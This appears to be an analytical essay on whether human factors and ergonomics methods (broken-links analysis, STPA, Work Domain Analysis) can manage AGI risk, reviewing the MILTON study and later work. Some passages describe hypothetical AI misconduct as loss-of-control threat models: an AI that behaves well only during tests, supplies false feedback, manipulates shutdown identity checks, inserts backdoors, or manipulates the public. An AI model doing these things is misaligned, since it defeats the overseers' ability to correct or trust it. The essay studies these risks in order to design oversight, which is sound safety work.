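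In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) tested EAST Broken Links, STPA and Net-HARMS to see whether the same analyst got similar results on a second attempt, and how well the results matched a benchmark. All three methods showed weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them. Salmon co-wrote the paper, and the group deserves credit for publishing such a lukewarm result about methods they use and, in some cases, invented. Results for an imagined AGI are harder to check because there is no benchmark to compare them with.

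The number of risks also doesn't measure how likely they are. A safety problem is not nine times as likely as MILTON leaving human control just because nine times as many codings concern safety. The totals depend on how finely the analysts divided the information. If they had listed crash data and injury data separately, for example, the safety total would probably have gone up even though the roads were no more dangerous. In the level-crossing study, an analyst rated each route to failure as low, medium or high for both probability and criticality. McLean and colleagues gave no such ratings for MILTON, and any ratings would have been largely guesswork.

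Salmon et al. also report 546 links in the social network, which appears to contradict their description of it. They write that the network included only links between MILTON and the other agents. With 33 agents, that allows at most 64 links, 32 going out from MILTON and 32 coming in.

The 546 links most likely include those among all 33 agents, not just MILTON's. That is about half of the 1,056 possible one-way links, which fits the reported density of .51. The published scores also imply that the police alone have 26 outgoing links, which would be impossible if every link involved MILTON. MILTON has about 19 outgoing links and 12 incoming. The team probably calculated its statistics for the full network and then broke only MILTON's links, though the paper does not explain this.

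If so, the 363 risks are still valid, but the team searched less of the network than its size suggests. They would have broken only about 31 of the 546 links between agents. They would not have considered, for example, an autonomous car failing to warn a cyclist. McLean and colleagues do say they present only a subset of the potential risks. They also broke links one at a time, although Stanton and Harvey had suggested studying several failures at once. These are significant gaps in a study of emergent risks, because such risks come from interactions.

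The biggest limitation is that breaking links, though good for finding missing information, is poor at finding bad goals. It can detect a bad goal only if the problem takes the form of a message that did not arrive. In one of the MILTON risks, for example, the people managing the AGI fail to pass on its objectives, so it may choose its own. The method would miss cases where they pass on the wrong objectives perfectly, or where MILTON understands the right ones but pursues them in a way nobody wanted.

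McLean and colleagues describe several such dangers in their discussion. MILTON might use social media to turn the public against human drivers, lobby governments to ban them or persuade insurers to raise their premiums. It might eventually recommend abolishing the road transport system because it kills so many people. None of these actions requires a broken link, and better information would probably make MILTON more effective at them. Work Domain Analysis is better suited to finding such risks because it includes values. The MILTON team used it to describe their system but relied on broken links to find the risks. This may be partly why conflicts over goals are much less prominent in their results than in the aircraft studies.

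## Has the call been answered, and what can be said against it?

The call has been only partly answered. Researchers outside HFE now use some of the methods Salmon and his co-authors recommended, but most seem to have learned them from Leveson's work, not from the 2023 article. It is hard to find public evidence that AI companies employ HFE specialists to work on AGI safety.

### Work that cites the group

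Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques that AGI companies could borrow from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. This is close to what Salmon et al. called for, but their article seems to have had little influence on the review. Its introduction cites Salmon et al. (2023) as one of five works showing that AGI had entered mainstream academic discussion, a point unrelated to HFE.

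Salmon et al. gave STPA the mildest of their three endorsements, "encouraged", but strongly recommended Delphi studies, lists of risk types, and risk matrices, which are grids for rating risks by likelihood and consequence. They left out techniques for making people perform routine tasks reliably, which are a large part of HFE, although they noted that these might become more relevant. Leaving them out was reasonable in 2023, when few people supervised AI agents. It looks worse now that approving an agent's actions has become a routine task on which safety can depend.

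Two reviews from 2025 also cite the group's work. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025), a survey of AGI research, lists both the 2023 article and the review by McLean and colleagues in its references. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) cites the paper on the fictional AGI Prometheus. These citations show that other researchers have found the work, but are weak evidence that anyone has used it.

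### Similar methods, reached independently

The most thorough independent work is *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025). They wrote it for the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and cite nothing by Salmon's group.

Barrett and colleagues chose STAMP mainly because it already treats safety problems as losses of control. They also thought that STPA's record with human organisations might carry over to AI. Like AI systems, people are hard to understand from the outside and sometimes deceive their supervisors, and a chief executive controls an organisation that is collectively much more capable than any one person. Barrett and colleagues admit that AI may differ in its speed and in how far it can scale up deception. The comparison also makes controlling AI look easier than it is, because a chief executive's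 employees think at roughly the same speed as their boss and can go to prison.

Their model is a simple loop in which a person controls a system that contains an AI. They took each part of the loop and listed ways the AI could cause the person to lose control:

| Part of the loop | Its job | One way to lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Human controller | Decide when to intervene | The organisation depends on the AI too much to switch it off |
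| Controller's understanding of the AI | Predict what the AI will do | The AI recognises tests and behaves well only during them |
| Means of intervening | Deliver updates or a shutdown | The AI manipulates the identity check and treats the controller as an imposter |
| System containing the AI | Do the work | The AI follows only the commands that suit its own goals |
| Feedback | Tell the controller what is happening | The AI supplies false information |

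The full list is meant to prompt people carrying out an STPA. Barrett and colleagues tried it on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag planned bombings. Staff check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the flags with other intelligence. If they miscalculate the agent's error rate from those samples, they may leave a faulty agent running or try to fix one that was working. They might also add a new keyword that interacts unexpectedly with what the agent has learned. As a result, a bomb could go off in a crowd without any malice on the AI's part.

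The study covers only one kind of control loop during operation. It leaves out AIs that modify themselves, groups of AI agents, and the managers and regulators above the human controller. Rasmussen's framework is best at describing those upper levels. Barrett and colleagues say it is an open question whether their approach would work for AGI. They suggest that if an AGI turned out to be uncontrollable, the analysis could still be useful by showing designers that they shouldn't build it.

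Barrett and colleagues also describe earlier work from 2025 by Simon Mylius, who applied STPA to an AI coding agent that might insert backdoors and leak sensitive information. He found that the method could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. None of this shows that STPA is the best available method, and Barrett and colleagues say they did not compare it with others.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), another independent work, draws on Leveson to respond to the International AI Safety Report. That report's definition of system safety already includes organisational structures and human factors, so at least the vocabulary has reached an official document.

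Google is exploring STAMP and uses STPA to prevent failures in its online services. Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025) presented the work at an engineering conference in *STPA for Software Systems*. Barroso had spent five years applying STPA and a related method to dozens of Google's critical internal systems. The work is about reliable software rather than AGI, but it means a leading AI developer already has engineers who know STPA.

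HFE's ideas about people have spread too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) starts from the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, two of whom work at the AI company Hugging Face and the third at the research institute Data & Society, argue that AI developers measure speed and accuracy while neglecting what overseers need. Salmon and his co-authors made much the same complaint about AGI programs.

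*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows two ideas about human organisations. One is span of control, here the number of AI agents a person can oversee without getting too tired or making too many mistakes. The other is the authority gradient, a difference in status that can stop junior staff from questioning an instruction. An AI agent could similarly fail to question an instruction from another agent that gives it work.

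### What HFE researchers did next

Missy Cummings, a co-author of the 2023 article, spoke about current AI at a June 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). She called maintenance a major and often overlooked risk. Someone has to keep updating an AI system and preparing its new data, and a system that works in one place may fail in another. Her example was Cruise, which expanded its self-driving cars to San Francisco without training them enough on articulated buses. This supports the article's proposal to involve HFE throughout the AGI lifecycle.

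Cummings also described a case in which people overseeing autonomous vehicles could not intervene to prevent a crash. In such a case, a company could truthfully say that it had a human in the loop. She wanted government oversight of any AI that could injure or kill, and a chief AI officer at organisations that develop or use potentially harmful AI.

In *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*, Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026) considered who should be responsible for what an AI does once an organisation deploys it. They insisted that the AI itself cannot be. They used a method from Cognitive Work Analysis, the family that includes Work Domain Analysis. A tool would normally sit at the level of physical objects, but they found the AI working above that level and influencing the system's values through the functions it performed.

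An AI that schedules road maintenance, for example, may affect how the road system balances safety against delays. Baber and colleagues suggest extending the traffic manager's role to cover maintenance scheduling, or giving highway engineers a new role working with the AI and confirming its schedule. These roles might also need more coordination with everyone else. This is more practical than the 2023 article, but a person who confirms a schedule will mostly be there to take the blame unless they have enough time and information to reject it.

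The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the field's main US professional body, has emphasised the adoption of AI rather than the risk of extinction. Its *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership* (2025) opens by arguing that successful adoption depends on users' trust and on whether AI helps them do their work. It also presents user-centred design as good business. This may well be the best way to interest a government that wants to lead in AI.

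### HFE inside the AI companies

OpenAI has advertised for an ergonomics specialist, but to work in its consumer products department rather than on AGI safety. The job, *Human Fit & Ergonomics Specialist* (2025), offered a salary of $310,000 to $393,000 and involved scanning people's bodies in 3D to work out which product shapes fitted them comfortably.

Two other listings, both from OpenAI, are closer to the subject. The *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics* job involves system-level hazard analyses and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a product is safe enough, but it covers robots, and the listing does not mention human factors. The *Researcher, Safety Oversight* job includes human-AI collaboration, a standard HFE topic, but as machine-learning research.

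Three job listings from one company cannot show that no AI developer uses HFE, since a company may employ HFE graduates under other job titles or hire consultants. Still, a search found no public listing or paper describing an HFE team working on AGI safety at any developer, so the article's complaint that HFE lacks influence probably still holds.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, offer a possible explanation. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. In every discipline they compared, researchers valued studies involving people more than they carried them out. Technical researchers had a weaker preference for such studies than sociotechnical researchers did, and collaborated across disciplines less than sociotechnical or governance researchers.

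Lack of time was the biggest barrier, followed by lack of money. One interviewee lost the funding for a planned $300,000 study of how people interact with AI, while another said a computational paper costs under $1,000. About 71% of those surveyed worked in universities, so the results are a poor guide to AI companies, where money is presumably less of a problem. Even so, a safety team under pressure to finish before a release has an obvious reason to prefer a benchmark to months of watching people work.

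### Is the approach too general?

A proposal to control AGI at every level of society may not give anyone in particular a task. Readers of an online post that made a similar sociotechnical argument raised this objection to the post, and one thought its argument amounted to saying that someone would have to do something. The four activities proposed in the 2023 article are open to the same objection. For example, a developer who agrees to "embed HFE throughout the lifecycle" still has to find out what that involves.

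The later work is more specific. Barrett and colleagues offer questions for a safety team to work through, and Baber and colleagues identify jobs that need doing. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate pauses and displays that help people catch up with what an agent has done. They also want employers to rotate overseers, train them to notice fatigue and give them practice in the underlying work. A company could start doing these things, though the pauses would slow down a product that customers buy partly for its speed. The objection is therefore strong against the article's general advice but weak against the methods.

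A harder problem is that the methods require a description of a system's tasks and goals, and a general-purpose model has no fixed list of either. The same model might write software for a bank and answer a patient's questions, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take.

HFE researchers can reply that they would analyse each deployment instead of the model. The intelligence agency's chat monitor has a definite purpose, staff and sources of feedback, even though the model inside it could do many other things. The same approach works for what may be the most important deployment, an AI company's use of agents to develop its next model. An analyst could find out who assigns the agents' work, who checks it and who can stop it.

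But this reply doesn't fully address risks that come from the model itself. If a model has a dangerous goal, that goal is present in every deployment, and people carrying out thousands of separate analyses could each treat it as a local problem. Several deployments could also fail at once, including those an organisation relied on to check the others. Someone would still have to study the model, and HFE is less useful for that.

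### A discipline recommending itself

Ten human factors researchers concluded that managing the risks of AGI requires more human factors work. They may be right, but economists or lawyers could easily have reached the same conclusion about their own fields.

The best reply is that others have independently taken up the approach. Barrett and colleagues had no apparent stake in HFE, and Google's engineers presumably found STPA useful, since they spent five years on it. However, STPA comes from safety engineering and people can use it without employing an HFE specialist, so its spread supports the article's case for systems methods more than its case for HFE.

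Mitchell and colleagues provide better support for HFE itself, because they rely on its research into attention, skill and situation awareness. They are not completely disinterested either, since Passi had already written about human oversight of AI. In any case, adoption shows that people find a method promising, not that it makes AI safer.

### Has the timetable overtaken it?

The group's papers cited estimates that AGI would arrive between 2040 and 2070. By December 2026, AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Software is only part of human intellectual work, but planning on AGI arriving that late now looks complacent.

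Shorter AGI timelines affect some parts of the proposal more than others. The analysis can be fairly quick, since the MILTON team needed only a few meetings to build its description and networks, but new laws and detailed regulations take years. An HFE researcher who expected AGI soon would therefore do better to work directly with developers than to publish in another discipline's journals and hope that developers read the work.

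More seriously, the people these methods rely on may no longer be able to follow what the AI is doing. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. That makes it riskier to depend on human awareness, as the proposed display of MILTON's plans does.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) warns that AI could produce more work than human overseers can keep up with long before it produces work that experts cannot understand. It also describes frontier labs moving away from human review of code.

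Giving the overseer an AI assistant does not necessarily help. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. In one test, the assistant offered up to three possible answers with reasons. On questions the AI model had got wrong when working alone, the raters' majority answer was right 36.7% of the time without the assistant and 20.6% with it. On questions the model had got right, the majority answer's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the assistant, so overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%.

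Those changes do not cancel out for an overseer, because the main reason for having a person there is to catch the AI's mistakes. The raters' accuracy at recognising detailed unsafe plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2%. A second kind of assistance, which divided each task into smaller parts, reduced accuracy to 84.9%.

These raters were online workers, not trained controllers, and Shi and colleagues caution that their comparisons do not prove that the assistance caused the changes. Suggested answers also differ from a display of an AI's plans. But the results are a reason not to assume that more information from the AI will make people better at supervising it.

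*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends that people make decisions at chosen points and pay closer attention to actions that are risky or hard to reverse. It would also let developers relax the approval requirements as agents prove reliable. That is sensible if the evidence of reliability is good, but Barrett and colleagues list relaxing safeguards too early as a way to lose control, because a period without accidents may just be luck.

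HFE researchers are well placed to help choose those points because they know a lot about when people stop paying attention. They would also need to design for the times when the overseer misses something. For example, a company could block an agent from making any payments, which would protect the money even if the overseer had stopped reading the requests.
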